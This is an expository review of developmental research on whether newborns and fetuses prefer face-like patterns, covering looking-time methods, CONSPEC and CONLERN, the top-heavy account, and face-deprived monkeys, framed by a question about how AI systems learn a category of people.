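# Infant detection of faces, animacy and agents as evidence that people are a salient learned category

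## The question and how infants are tested

Infants attend to other people from very early in life. Newborns prefer to look at face-like patterns, even ones as simple as three dark blobs placed like two eyes and a mouth. Within the first year, infants also react to what a person, a puppet or even a moving shape seems to be trying to do. Psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about where such abilities come from. Cain's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* describes two camps. Nativists hold that certain concepts or knowledge are part of the mind's initial state, or develop from it without needing input from the environment. Empiricists hold that people acquire them from experience, chiefly by learning.

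The dispute bears on artificial intelligence (AI) because of an argument by analogy. Researchers in AI alignment, who try to make AI systems act as people intend, would like to know whether a system that learns about the world will come to have "people" among its categories. Infants look like an encouraging precedent. The argument has three steps:

1. Infants single out people early, when they have seen little of the world.
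2. People must therefore be an easy category to learn, one that any good learner would find.
3. An AI trained on data about the world would therefore single out people too.

Detecting people early doesn't by itself show that the category is easy to learn, because evolution may have given infants a detector for faces or living movement before they see anything. Cain argues that learning takes time and can be dangerous where survival depends on the result, so humans may well have innate knowledge of the parts of the world that stayed constant and mattered. Other people fit that description about as well as anything does. If infants do have this head start, their speed is evidence of it rather than of how easy the category is to learn. An AI without the head start might learn the category slowly, or divide the world into different categories.

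Nativists start from the same observation, that the ability appears early, but conclude that it is innate. Their "poverty of the stimulus" argument is that a child can't have learned an ability that appears before the child could have had the experiences needed to learn it. Whether early appearance suggests that a category is easy to learn or built in therefore depends on whether one already assumes it is learned. Choosing between these explanations takes separate evidence about what the infant had seen and what it started with.

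The phrase "single out" is also ambiguous, because a system could represent people well without privileging them. A category is privileged when a system gives it special weight in attention, learning or goals. A speech-recognition system has to represent the difference between "p" and "b", but it doesn't have to privilege either sound. An infant who keeps turning towards faces is giving them extra attention as well as telling them apart from other things.

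### Innate, prior, learned, natural

Scientists have never agreed on a definition of "innate", according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Distinction Between Innate and Acquired Characteristics* (2009), and the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan was already complaining about the confusion in 1895. Philosophers usually dismiss "not learned" as an inadequate definition, though Ritchie remarks that it is tempting to fall back on it. One difficulty is that some things are acquired without being learned, such as cuts and scratches, an example from the article *Innateness*.

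In the narrow sense needed here, a response to faces is innate if infants have it without having learned it from experience of faces. It may still depend on light, nutrition and a working retina, and it may appear after birth, since many unlearned traits mature later.

This sense also fits what experiments can establish. In controlled rearing, researchers raise an animal from birth or hatching while withholding or fixing a chosen kind of experience. Early researchers of animal behaviour raised songbirds that never heard their own species sing, and if a bird produced the typical song anyway, they called the song innate. The psychologist Daniel Lehrman objected in 1953 that such an experiment shows only that the withheld experience was unnecessary. Niko Tinbergen, a founder of the field, came to agree.

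"Prior" is a wider term that covers anything built into a learner before it sees data that makes some categories easier to learn or more attended to than others. A face detector would be a prior, but so would a general visual bias. One hypothesis in the review *Face Processing in Early Development* is that the part of the retina serving the upper visual field has more receptors, so newborns favour any pattern with more elements at the top. They would then favour faces, which have two eyes above one mouth, even if nothing built into them were specific to faces. Neural networks also have priors, in how their layers connect and in their training objective.

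A learned regularity is a pattern that the learner picks up from the data, such as a mouth usually moving when a voice sounds. An ability can combine learned and innate parts in any proportion. In *Nativism, Empiricism, and Knowledge*, Spelke (1998) ordered theories of how infants come to represent physical objects by how much of this development they attribute to encounters with objects, from all of it to none. She thought studies of infants had not yet ruled out any part of this range.

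In alignment research, the idea that the world itself might make some categories easy to learn is called the natural abstraction hypothesis. John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, explained it in the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*. He claims that the physical world has a broad class of abstractions on which many kinds of mind will converge under selection pressure, that these are mostly the abstractions humans use, and that they mostly come from information that stays relevant at a distance. Noise wipes out nearly all the detail about any small chunk of the world before it can affect anything far away, leaving only a short summary. For example, a water bottle contains an astronomical number of particles, yet about six numbers describe its position. Wentworth applies the idea to a baby who learns the word "apple" from one or two examples. If an image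 holds about a million bits, there are 2^(2^1,000,000) possible rules for sorting images into apples and non-apples, and finding the right one by brute force would take about 2^1,000,000 labelled examples. The baby must therefore start with some notion of what sort of thing a word could refer to, and Wentworth suggests that natural abstractions provide it.

### Face, animate thing, agent, human being

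"Infants recognise people" can mean several things. A face is a visual pattern that three blobs on a card can form, and that a person seen from behind doesn't show. An animate thing is alive and moves itself, so a beetle is animate but a doll with a realistic face is not. An agent is anything that an observer treats as acting for a goal. It need not be alive or look alive, and experimenters routinely use puppets, animated objects and two-dimensional characters as agents. A human being usually shows a face and is also animate and an agent, so the three categories are easy to confuse. But an alignment researcher would want an AI to recognise a human being even when that person is asleep under a blanket, with no visible face or goal.

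Even strongly nativist theories do not always propose an innate category for humans. Spelke's core knowledge theory holds that infants begin with a handful of evolved systems for understanding different parts of the world. In Cain's summary, one system deals with agents, including both people and animals, and another deals with social beings, who share experiences and form bonds. Neither system is specific to humans. An experiment showing that infants recognize agents therefore does not by itself show that they have a concept of humans. Similarly, an AI that had learned only the concept "agent" might group people with dogs, chess programs and companies.

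### Three ways to use a look

Infants cannot answer questions and are poor at reaching and searching, but they can move their eyes. *What's in a look?* (Aslin, 2007) recalls that ophthalmology textbooks in the early 1960s still described newborns as blind. Looking-time methods, which Robert Fantz had begun to develop in the late 1950s, changed that view. Three of these methods provide much of the evidence about faces, animals and agents. The looking times in the examples below are invented unless a source is named.

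The visual preference method is the simplest. An experimenter shows an infant two pictures side by side and times how long the infant looks at each. Suppose a group of newborns looks at a face-like pattern for 12 seconds on average and at the same pattern upside down for 8. The face-like pattern gets 60% of the looking time, compared with the 50% expected if the infants had no preference. If the difference from 50% is statistically reliable, the infants can tell the patterns apart, and something about the upright one holds their gaze. An even split would be much less informative because, as Aslin points out, infants may see a difference and prefer neither picture.

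Habituation avoids this problem by first showing the infant one picture repeatedly until the infant loses interest. Each trial ends when the infant looks away for a second or two. The repetition usually stops when average looking time over three successive trials has fallen to half the average of the first three. For example, an infant who starts with looks of 20, 18 and 16 seconds averages 18, so the repetition continues until three trials in a row average 9 seconds or less, such as 10, 9 and 7. The experimenter then shows a new picture. If looking rises to 14 seconds, while infants who see the old picture again stay at about 8, the first group must have noticed the change and remembered the old picture.

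The same method can test for categories if the boring phase uses a variety of pictures. If infants see a series of different cats and then regain more interest in a dog than in a new cat, this suggests that they had grouped the cats together. Aslin is wary of this use because the result depends on how much the cats differ from one another compared with how much they differ from the dog, and researchers rarely have an independent measure of either.

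The violation-of-expectation method tests whether infants look longer at events that should surprise them. Margoni, Surian and Baillargeon (2024), in *The Violation-of-Expectation Paradigm*, trace it to a 1985 experiment on whether infants know that hidden objects still exist. Renée Baillargeon and her colleagues habituated infants of five and a half months to a screen that swung through 180 degrees, like a drawbridge, and then put a box in its path. In the possible event, the screen rose, hid the box and stopped against it at 120 degrees. In the impossible event, it swung the full 180 degrees as if the box were gone. The infants looked longer at the impossible event, even though they were already used to seeing the screen move that way.

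Kunin, Piccolo and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptual and conceptual novelty independently guide infant looking behaviour*, define two quantities that such an experiment yields. Say that an infant looks for 8 seconds on the last habituation trial, 10 seconds when the screen stops at the box, and 13 seconds when it passes through. Then:

- violation of expectation = unexpected − expected = 13 − 10 = 3 seconds
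- perceptual novelty = expected − last habituation = 10 − 8 = 2 seconds

Across 76 studies of agents and objects, with 1,899 infants aged 3 to 12 months, Kunin and colleagues found average looking-time effects of 2.1 seconds for violation of expectation and 1.7 seconds for perceptual novelty. In one design, infants watch a figure leap over a barrier, which then changes so that the same leap is no longer the most direct route. Longer looking at the old leap than at a new, direct path suggests that the infants expected the figure to reach its goal efficiently.

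### What a looking difference can show

A reliable difference in looking shows that infants distinguish two things under the conditions of the test, but not why they distinguish them. Aslin imagines a politician's husband and a member of the opposition party watching her victory speech. Both watch her face for the same length of time, the husband to share her joy and the opponent to look for something to use at the next election, so looking time alone can't distinguish their reasons.

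Dunn and Bremner (2016), in *Investigating looking and social looking measures*, habituated 6-month-olds to an object and then either showed them a different one or covertly switched the object for another, which ought to be surprising as well as new. Looking time rose in both cases and did not distinguish them, but social looking was more frequent after the covert switch.

Despite that result, Kunin and colleagues found evidence across their whole collection that "surprise" in these experiments is more than a response to visual novelty. Infants who habituated faster later looked longer at visually novel events, but their habituation speed did not predict their response to unexpected ones. Younger infants responded more strongly to unexpected events, while age made no reliable difference to the response to novelty. If a single process produced both responses, the same factors should have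 affected both. There were some signs that journals had favoured positive results. One correction for this reduced the standardised size of the expectation effect from 0.29 to 0.17, which is small but still clearly above zero.

The method can detect expectations if each experiment rules out other explanations. Infants sometimes look longer at what is familiar, even after they have met the habituation criterion, and Kosie (2023), introducing a large study of the question, calls the causes of infants' visual preferences poorly understood. A preference for the familiar could explain the drawbridge result, since the impossible event repeated the swing that infants had already seen. But when Baillargeon's team placed the box out of the screen's path, infants no longer looked longer at that swing, even though it was just as familiar.

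Margoni and colleagues therefore hold that a looking difference in the main condition is never enough without such controls. One of their examples also involves animacy. Nine-month-olds looked longer when a person gave two items to one animated penguin puppet and none to another than when each puppet got one. When the puppets neither moved nor talked, infants looked equally at both outcomes, even though the display was just as uneven. This suggests that the infants in the main condition weren't looking longer merely because the uneven display was more eye-catching.

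### Newborns and the effects of experience

Even a well-controlled result usually leaves the origin of an ability open, as Margoni and colleagues acknowledge. An ability present in newborns is not necessarily innate, because learning can begin before birth. Mallard ducklings prefer their species' maternal call at hatching, even when they have developed in isolated eggs. The review *Developmental and dynamic systems* describes how Gilbert Gottlieb noticed that ducklings vocalise inside the egg. When he prevented them from doing so, the preference vanished, and silenced ducklings that heard a chicken's call before hatching preferred the chicken's call. *How did vocal communication come to dominate human language?* describes how superb fairy-wren chicks learn a vocal "password" in the egg from their mother's calls.

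Infants can also learn very quickly after birth, so even studies of two-day-olds do not test infants without experience. *The Development of Attentional Biases for Faces in Infancy* describes an experiment in which 45-hour-old infants preferred their mother's face to a stranger's after an average of about four hours with her.

These cases should not count for too much with faces. An animal in a womb or an egg can hear a good deal but see very little, so the duckling result applies less readily to a visual pattern. The review *Face detection mechanisms* notes that newly hatched chicks and tortoises prefer face-like patterns without having seen a face, and concludes that the mechanism must be innate. This argument is much better than one based only on newborns' behavior, because it specifies which experience the animals lacked. It still requires evidence that the animals were responding to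 a face rather than to a top-heavy arrangement of blobs.

Evidence that experience changes an ability does not show that experience created it. Over the first months, infants' perception of faces becomes specialised for the kinds of face they see most. This would happen whether they began with nothing or with a rough template that they refined. *Face perception and processing in early infancy* favours the template account, in which infants are born with a broad, coarsely tuned system that exposure narrows to human faces. Observing ordinary infants cannot easily separate the two accounts, because they see faces from their first day. Monkeys, however, can be raised without seeing faces. *Face processing in animal models* reports that Japanese macaques raised this way for several months still preferred faces, and then became tuned to whichever species' faces they saw.

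## Newborns and fetuses looking at face-like patterns

In 1975 Goren, Sarty and Wu tested infants whose median age was nine minutes. They slowly moved a head-shaped figure across each infant's view, showing a schematic face, the same features scrambled, or no features. The newborns followed the face further with their eyes and heads than they followed the other figures. They had had little time to learn what a face looks like, and Morton and Johnson (1991), in *CONSPEC and CONLERN*, point out that the delivery staff and experimenters had worn partial face masks.

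Psychologists largely ignored this result for over a decade, perhaps because it clashed with what they knew about slightly older infants. One-month-olds look about equally long at a schematic face and a scrambled one, while two-month-olds prefer the face. A preference that is present nine minutes after birth, missing at one month and back at two months doesn't fit gradual learning or the steady maturing of a single brain system, although the change between one and two months would fit gradual learning on its own.

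Johnson, Dziurawiec, Ellis and Morton repeated the experiment and published the results in 1991. They tested 24 newborns within an hour of birth, at 37 minutes on average. Each baby lay on the experimenter's lap under a large protractor. The experimenter shuffled three white, head-shaped cards and saw only their identical backs, so she didn't know which pattern the baby was looking at. She moved each card sideways at about 5 degrees per second. On average the babies turned their eyes 48 degrees to follow the face, 40 degrees for the scrambled face and 21 degrees for the blank card. Scrambled features therefore increased tracking by 19 degrees over the blank card, and arranging them as a face added another 8. The babies did prefer the face, but this preference was modest compared with their general liking for patterns.

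The same team then tested which parts of the face mattered. They showed 41 newborns a full schematic face, three dark squares in the positions of the eyes and mouth, the same squares upside down, and a scrambled face. The babies' eyes followed the full face further than the inverted squares or the scrambled face. The distance for the upright squares was in between, and did not differ reliably from that for the full face (p = 0.064) or the inverted squares. Morton and Johnson took the simplest reading, that three blobs are enough. This experiment alone is weak support for that, but several later teams found that newborns prefer the upright squares to the inverted ones.

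### CONSPEC and CONLERN

To explain why the preference disappears and returns, the researchers ran two kinds of test on infants aged 5, 10 and 19 weeks. In the looking test, infants sat in front of a screen and saw one pattern at a time until they looked away. In the tracking test, the pattern stayed still while a motor slowly rotated the infant's chair, so the infant had to keep turning to see it.

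| Age | Tracking test | Looking test |
|---|---|---|
| Under 70 minutes | Face followed furthest (moving cards) | Not run |
| 5 weeks | Face followed furthest | No preference |
| 10 weeks | No preference | Face looked at longest |
| 19 weeks | No preference | Face looked at least |

Morton and Johnson concluded that the two tests depend on different mechanisms. If a single mechanism faded and then recovered, the tests should agree at any given age, but they disagree at 5 weeks. If tracking were just the more sensitive test, the 10-week-olds should have shown a preference in tracking too. The conclusion depends heavily on the 5-week-olds' tracking, where the overall effect was only just significant (38 infants, p = 0.043). When the researchers split that group by age, only the infants under about a month still followed the face further than the scrambled patterns.

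Morton and Johnson named the early mechanism CONSPEC, from "conspecific", meaning a member of the same species. It holds some information about how the parts of a face are arranged, and it works without the infant having seen a face. The information can be very crude. Three high-contrast blobs in the right relative positions, on something of about the right size, might be enough, and they thought even two circles side by side might do. They suggested that CONSPEC depends on older structures beneath the cortex, such as the superior colliculus, which helps to direct the eyes. It makes the infant orient towards a face at the edge of vision. Newborns can't follow a moving object smoothly. They let it drift about 10 degrees away and then jump to it, so a tracking test is a series of such orienting movements. CONSPEC plays no part in a test where the infant is already looking straight at a single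 pattern, which would explain why one-month-olds fail it.

CONLERN, the system that learns what faces look like, begins to control looking at about two months, as the cortex takes over. Morton and Johnson saw no reason to think it was specialised for faces. It might be an ordinary visual learning system that gets a lot of practice with faces because CONSPEC keeps turning the infant towards them. In support, they cite Diamond and Carey's study of dog-show judges. Adults are much worse at recognising upside-down faces than upright ones, and some researchers had taken this as a sign of a system specialised for faces. The judges showed the same effect for dogs, but only for breeds they had judged for at least ten years.

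By five months, infants have apparently learned enough about faces through CONLERN to find a still, black-and-white drawing of one dull. When the researchers made the drawing's features move, five-month-olds preferred the face again.

If the newborns were learning to prefer faces during their first half-hour, the older ones should have shown a stronger preference. Morton and Johnson found the opposite. The correlation between age and preference was slightly negative (−0.20) among the 41 newborns and more negative (−0.50) among 20 infants on their second day. This isn't conclusive, since very fast learning could be over within minutes.

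### Faces or top-heavy patterns?

Newborns might prefer face-like patterns for reasons that have nothing to do with faces. The linear systems model is one such explanation. Mathematically, any picture is a sum of striped patterns of different widths and directions. The amplitude spectrum gives the contrast of each set of stripes, and the phase spectrum gives their relative positions. Newborns can hardly see anything finer than about two stripes per degree of visual angle. According to the model, they look longest at whatever has the most contrast in the stripe widths they see best, and phase makes no difference. They would then look longer at a face because its features are large and dark.

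In 1987, Kleiner tested whether the amplitude spectrum of a pattern determines how attractive it is to newborns by swapping the spectra of a schematic face and a lattice. If it does, a hybrid with the face's amplitude spectrum and the lattice's phase spectrum should be as attractive as the face. But when 48 infants, who were 1.7 days old on average, saw the two together, they spent 69% of their looking time on the face. Morton and Johnson took this as evidence for CONSPEC, although Kleiner did not.

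Contrast also matters, since Morton and Johnson's team found that newborns follow a well-chosen checkerboard further than a face. But Umilta, Simion and Valenza found in *Newborn's Preference for Faces* that newborns attended to a face-like pattern even when a non-face with ideal sensory properties appeared beside it.

Simion and Umiltà later helped to develop the idea that newborns simply favour "top-heavy" patterns, which was a more serious rival to CONSPEC. Nearly every experiment that compared upright with inverted faces had also compared top-heavy with bottom-heavy patterns. Kleiner's experiment had the same flaw, because her face was top-heavy and her hybrid was close to symmetrical. Simion's group first showed newborns five black elements in a square frame, arranged in shapes such as an upright and an inverted T. None of these looked like a face, and the newborns preferred whichever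 version had more elements at the top.

In *Newborns’ Preference for Faces*, Turati, Simion and colleagues ran three comparisons using head-shaped outlines containing three black squares. Each infant was one to four days old and saw two patterns side by side.

To test top-heaviness without a face, the researchers put two squares in the upper part of a pattern and one in the lower part, shifted sideways so that they did not line up as eyes and a mouth. A second pattern was the same arrangement upside down. Sixteen newborns looked at the top-heavy version for an average of 54 seconds and the bottom-heavy one for 38, and 13 of them looked longer at the top-heavy version.

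To test whether newborns prefer a face-like arrangement when top-heaviness is equal, they paired the same lopsided, top-heavy pattern with a face-like one. If CONSPEC drives the preference, newborns should look longer at the face-like pattern. Fifteen newborns looked at the face-like pattern for 41 seconds and at the lopsided one for 35, which was not a reliable difference.

Finally, they gave each outline only one of the two properties. One outline had the three squares arranged like a face, but all in the lower half. The other had them in the upper half, arranged like an upside-down face. The newborns looked at the upper, inverted arrangement for 44 seconds and the lower, face-like one for 23.

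The last comparison has the most striking numbers but is a slightly odd test of CONSPEC, because a head with its eyes, nose and mouth squeezed into the chin doesn't look much like a face. The middle comparison is fairer, but it tested 15 infants and didn't provide evidence that they preferred the face. The face did get 54% of the looking time, and 11 of the 15 looked at it more often, so a small preference for faces over equally top-heavy patterns could easily have gone undetected. The experiment does rule out a preference for the face arrangement so strong that newborns ignore other things.

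Turati and colleagues saw three ways to interpret their results. Newborns might have a face template so loose that most top-heavy patterns activate it. They might have a face template but also other, stronger preferences. Or they might have no face template and turn to faces because faces are top-heavy. Turati and colleagues favoured the last as the most economical, because a template loose enough to accept a T made of squares hardly counts as a template for faces. The review *Why Faces Are Not Special to Newborns* argues more generally that broad biases in early vision direct infants towards certain things, and that specialised face processing then develops from these biases through experience.

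The infants in Turati's experiments had already spent one to four days among people, so they may have learned to like faces first and then carried this preference over to other top-heavy patterns. Turati and colleagues accept this possibility and say that their experiments can't show whether either preference is innate.

### Contrast and brain responses

In *Newborns' preference for face-relevant stimuli*, Farroni, Johnson and Csibra (2005) reversed the contrast of both schematic and realistic images. Newborns preferred the upright image only when the areas around the eyes and mouth were darker than their surroundings. If newborns only preferred patterns with more elements at the top, reversing the contrast should not matter, because it leaves the arrangement just as top-heavy.

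Real faces have this pattern of contrast because light usually comes from above and leaves the eye sockets in shadow, and because a person making eye contact shows a dark pupil against the white of the eye. The researchers thought that newborns might be sensitive to either contrast. A defender of the top-heavy account could answer that newborns have one general bias towards top-heavy patterns and another towards dark spots on light backgrounds. That would also fit, but the more biases this account needs, and the more closely they together describe a face, the less the two accounts differ in substance.

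Brain recordings give a more direct comparison. In *Cortical route for facelike pattern processing in human newborns*, Buiatti, Di Giorgio and colleagues (2019) used frequency tagging. A pattern appears and disappears at a fixed rate while EEG electrodes on the scalp record the infant's brain activity, and the strength of the activity at that rate shows how strongly the brain responds to the pattern. Upright face-like patterns produced a clearly larger response than inverted ones. More importantly for this dispute, they also produced a larger response than patterns that were top-heavy but not face-like. The activity seemed to come from a network mostly on the right side of the cortex, which partly overlapped with the adult face-processing network.

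This is the best evidence that the newborn brain treats a face-like pattern as more than a top-heavy one. It also complicates the two-process theory, which gives the cortex little role in the newborn preference. But it doesn't show that the difference in the cortex causes newborns to look, and the infants had again seen some faces by the time of the test. Rekow, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *Emergence of Neural Face Selectivity in Infants Younger Than 4 Months Old*, describe the evidence for face-selective brain responses in the first four months as mixed, especially when images appear in quick succession.

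### Looking before birth

All of these newborns had been able to see for at least a few minutes. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2017) avoided this problem in *The Human Fetus Preferentially Engages with Face-like Visual Stimuli* by testing fetuses between 33 and 36 weeks old. They shone three red laser dots through the mother's abdomen, arranged relative to the fetus's head as either a face-like triangle (two dots above one) or its inverse. An experimenter placed the light to the side of the fetus's face and moved it away for five seconds, five times for each orientation, while ultrasound recorded head movements.

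Reid and colleagues scanned 83 fetuses and analysed 39. They excluded most of the others because the fetus seemed deeply asleep or the scan was too poor. Over the five presentations, the fetuses turned towards the face-like dots 1.14 times on average and towards the inverted dots 0.52 times. The researchers concluded that the preference doesn't require experience after birth, but left open whether it is innate or triggered by patterned light reaching the womb.

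Scheel, Ritchie and colleagues (2018), in *Methodological problems in a study of fetal visual perception*, argued that three substantial problems with the method and analysis put these conclusions in doubt. Reid, Dunn and colleagues (2018) replied in *Response to Scheel et al*, grouping the objections into analytical decisions, fetal behaviour, and the way light passes through the mother's tissue. They defended their choices as the most appropriate for an unexplored area of research, and said the best test would be for another laboratory to repeat the work.

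The question about light is worth working through, because if the dots blur together there is no triangle to see. (One of the critics, Steven Jacques, wrote the review of tissue optics that Reid's team had relied on.) Reid's team estimated the width of the blurred dot as

width = 2 × tissue thickness × tan(arccos *g*),

where *g* measures how far light keeps its direction when it scatters, and is about 0.98 for fat. With 30 mm of tissue this gives a blur about 12 mm wide. The dots were 15 mm apart, so they would stay separate, but only just. By the same formula they start to merge at about 37 mm of tissue. The mothers in the study averaged 27 mm but ranged up to almost 70 mm, so some of the fetuses probably faced a single red smudge. The formula also leaves out any further spreading in the fluid between the wall of the womb and the eye.

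Another problem is that the experimenter who moved the light knew which way up it was. The people who later counted the head turns didn't know, but that wouldn't help if the experimenter had unconsciously moved the two patterns differently.

A second laboratory, in Turin, used the same kind of light but watched the lens of the eye rather than the head. Ronga, Poles and colleagues reported the results in *At First Sight* (2025). They recruited 60 women, 20 each at 26, 31 and 37 weeks of pregnancy. At 37 weeks, the 17 fetuses with usable data moved their eyes in 66% of trials with the face-like pattern and 52% of trials with the inverted one. The comparison across ages included only 9, 8 and 9 fetuses. Together, these fetuses moved their eyes in 52% of face-like trials and 36% of inverted ones, and the size of the difference did not change reliably with age. Ronga and colleagues concluded that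 the preference is present by 26 weeks, about when the connections between the thalamus (a relay station for the senses) and the cortex first form. Among the nine youngest fetuses, those with a larger thalamus showed a larger difference.

This replication is encouraging because it used a different measure and the result came out the same way. But the youngest group is tiny, and a correlation in nine fetuses is very weak evidence. The recordings also did not show where the eyes were pointing. Ronga's team counted lens movements in any direction, so they found more eye movement during the face-like pattern, not a preference for looking at it. Again, the person holding the light knew its orientation, though not the hypothesis.

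Even if both results are right, they do little to decide between CONSPEC and the top-heavy account, because the main comparison was between a top-heavy and a bottom-heavy triangle. Ronga and colleagues cite a study by Reissland's team in which fetuses turned more to face-like patterns whether or not the patterns were top-heavy, but that study had nine participants.

The fetal results are also hard to reconcile with Farroni's. The fetuses saw bright dots on a dark background, the contrast that abolished the preference in newborns. Reid's team noticed the mismatch in stimuli and pointed to a computer model of the fetal visual system that responds most to white dots on black. If that model is right, the preferred contrast must reverse around birth, and nobody has a good explanation for why it would. For now, the newborns tested within minutes of birth are better evidence than the fetuses that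 the preference isn't learned from seeing faces.

### What a few days of faces can do

Newborns learn to prefer their mother's face within hours, and Slater (2000) describes a study in which they seemed to recognise a face after seeing it for only 0.8 seconds. In *Neural Pathways of Visual Face Recognition Immediately After Birth*, Lai, Ciacchella and colleagues (2025) tested infants who were about five hours old on average. They showed each infant a photograph of one woman for a minute, then mixed it with photographs of 50 other women. They had asked staff to keep their own faces out of the infants' sight beforehand where possible. EEG responses to the known face differed from responses to the new ones, but only 11 of the 23 infants recruited had usable recordings.

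Damon, Laboissière and colleagues (2026) used this sort of learning to challenge the idea of a template in *What can face preference in newborns tell us about their face representation?*, published in *Child Development*. They showed White infants aged two to five days an adult's face beside a newborn's. Both faces have two eyes above a mouth, so neither a three-blob template nor a top-heavy bias gives an obvious reason to prefer one. Familiarity does give a reason to prefer the adult's face, because a newborn in a maternity ward sees plenty of adults and hardly any other newborns.

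Twenty-one infants who saw White faces the right way up preferred the adult. The effect was large, with an average preference of 0.95 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*). Neither the 22 infants who saw Chinese faces nor the 23 who saw the White faces upside down showed a preference for the adult. If a simple visual feature such as stronger contrast made adult faces attractive, infants should have preferred them upside down too. Damon and colleagues therefore favour learned familiarity as the explanation over a structural bias or attention to particular features.

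With groups this small, the missing preferences are harder to interpret than the one that appeared. A group of 22 has only about a 60% chance of detecting a medium-sized preference (*d* = 0.5), so the experiment could have missed a weaker preference for Chinese adults. Results from older infants give the overall pattern some support. *An adult face bias in infants that is modulated by face race* reports the same result at three and a half and six months, with Caucasian infants preferring adult faces to infant ones only if the faces were upright and Caucasian. *Three-month-olds, but not newborns, prefer own-race faces* is harder to reconcile with the pattern, because it found no preference for own-race faces in the first days of life. If a few days are enough to make newborns favour adults of a familiar race over babies, one might expect them to favour those adults over adults of another race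 too. This is only a guess, but the difference between adults and newborns may be easier to see than the difference between races.

The experiment tested which of two faces newborns prefer. It doesn't show why they turn to faces rather than other things, which is what CONSPEC was meant to explain. An infant could start with a crude template that directs it to faces and, by the third day, have learned a good deal about the faces it has seen. Familiarity convincingly explains the preferences of Damon's infants, who were two to five days old, but is hard to apply to Goren's, who were nine minutes old.

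### Training before sight

In *Learning Innate Face Preferences* (2003), the computer scientists James Bednar and Risto Miikkulainen proposed a middle position between an inborn face template and learning from sight. The visual system is active well before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina, and during REM sleep the brainstem sends bursts of activity to the visual areas of the brain. Bednar and Miikkulainen suggested that this activity might serve as training data. Genes would specify a source of simple patterns and a general learning system, which would become a rough face detector by learning from those patterns.

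They built a simulation to test whether this could work. It had four layers: artificial light receptors, cells that respond to light or dark spots, units representing the primary visual cortex, and above those, units that each took in a larger part of the image. Connections grew stronger between units that were active at the same time, which is a standard model of learning in the brain. Units excited their neighbours and inhibited more distant units, so different units came to specialise in different patterns.

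The modellers first fed in fuzzy discs, a stand-in for retinal waves, and the cortex layer developed units that responded to lines at particular angles. They then trained the top layer on internally generated patterns of three blobs in a triangle. At this point, which corresponded to birth, the network had never received an image of a face. Its top layer still responded more strongly to the face-like patterns from the newborn experiments than to the other patterns, and it responded to photographs of faces too. After further training on realistic face images, the same layer learned those, and its response to the schematic patterns declined, much as infants' response does during the second month.

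The modellers put the triangles in themselves, and nobody has shown that spontaneous activity in the brain of a human fetus contains anything like three blobs in the right arrangement. Without such evidence, the model moves the template from the wiring to a pattern generator, and evolution still has to supply the template. However, the model allows one system to have a preference at birth and go on learning, so there is no need for a separate CONSPEC that switches off when CONLERN takes over. The genes also need to specify only a rough pattern, because learning builds the detector. Engineers do something similar when they train a neural network on artificial images before real ones.

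A face preference of this kind would be innate even though learning produced it, because none of the learning came from faces. An experiment showing that newborns have never seen a face therefore can't distinguish a hard-wired template from one learned without exposure to faces.

### How little a newborn needs

Whichever account is right, very little information is involved. A newborn with a top-heavy bias can tell an upright face from an inverted one just by detecting which half of the pattern has more in it. A three-blob template takes eight numbers: two coordinates for each blob, an overall size, and whether the blobs are darker or lighter than the background. Morton and Johnson did not think CONSPEC had to be specific to humans, since it only had to pick out a parent's face from the other things an infant commonly sees. They had too little data to say whether it could tell a human face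 from another primate's, and they warned against crediting newborns with any idea of what a face means. A later section covers how newborns respond to monkey faces.

A newborn with such a template still has to learn nearly everything about people. It can't know from the template that a face seen from the side is still a face, that the face belongs to a body that moves by itself, or that the person is still there after turning away. It also can't use the template to tell its mother from a stranger, or either of them from three dark squares on a card.

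A small bias could still make a large difference, because each extra turn towards a face gives the learning system another example. If CONLERN is a general-purpose learner, infants may become good at processing faces largely because the bias keeps turning them towards faces. They might also become good at it without the bias, though more slowly, since adults so often lean over their cots. Testing this would require keeping faces away from an infant for months, which researchers have been able to do only with monkeys.

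## Monkeys raised without seeing faces

Two laboratories have raised infant macaques for months without letting them see faces, with opposite results. Yoichi Sugita, working in Japan, found that the monkeys still preferred faces. Margaret Livingstone's laboratory at Harvard Medical School found no such preference, and found that the brain regions that normally specialise in faces had not developed.

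### Sugita's macaques

Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, raised infant Japanese macaques for 6 to 24 months without letting them see a face. He then compared how long they looked at different photographs. According to the summary in *Seeing two faces together* (Méary, Li and colleagues, 2014), the deprived monkeys preferred faces to objects but had no preference between monkey and human faces. Adult macaques from an ordinary colony preferred monkey faces to both human faces and objects.

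Sugita also tested whether the monkeys could tell faces apart by showing each one the same face repeatedly and then pairing it with a new one. He reported that the deprived monkeys noticed the new face whether the faces were human or monkey. Each monkey then saw real faces of only one of the two species for a month, and afterwards readily distinguished only faces of that species. Sugita concluded that macaques begin with a broad face prototype that doesn't depend on experience, and that the first real faces they see make it more specific.

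ScienceBlog's *Sure faces are special, but why?* describes a talk in which Sugita gave more detail about monkeys kept from seeing faces for 12 months. They had no contact with other monkeys, and their human carers wore masks. The monkeys preferred faces in photographs even with the contrast reversed, but not upside down. After a week of seeing real human faces, they no longer preferred the reversed-contrast ones.

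The upside-down result fits a face template and a top-heavy bias equally well. The contrast result is more surprising, because Farroni's team found that reversing the contrast abolished the preference in human newborns, which suggested a fairly specific template. But those newborns had already seen some faces. If human infants learn as Sugita's monkeys did, they may learn within days how light and dark are arranged on a face, and Farroni's result would then be weaker evidence about what is innate.

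ScienceBlog reports second-hand that Sugita acknowledged the monkeys might have learned about faces by touching their own. Masks can't rule this out, though it isn't obvious how touching its own face would teach a monkey to prefer photographs of faces.

### The welders' masks

In *Seeing faces is necessary for face-patch formation*, Arcaro, Schade and colleagues (2017) compared three face-deprived rhesus macaques, one male and two female, with four controls. Staff in welders' masks raised the deprived monkeys by hand and played with them several times a day, so the monkeys often saw and felt human hands and bodies. They had colourful toys, soft towels and fur-covered surrogates that hung from the cage and moved when the monkeys moved. A curtain hid the other monkeys in the room, but the deprived monkeys could still hear and smell them. According to Harvard Medical School's *Face Value*, the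 controls spent time with their mothers in early infancy and then lived with other young macaques.

The deprivation lasted about a year but wasn't total, because the researchers had to show the monkeys faces to test their responses. They didn't include faces in looking tests until the monkeys were more than 90 days old, or show blocks of faces in the scanner until the monkeys were between 151 and 225 days old. Testing took at most two hours a week, and faces were a small part of it. This exposure should have helped the monkeys develop normal responses to faces, so it doesn't explain why they didn't.

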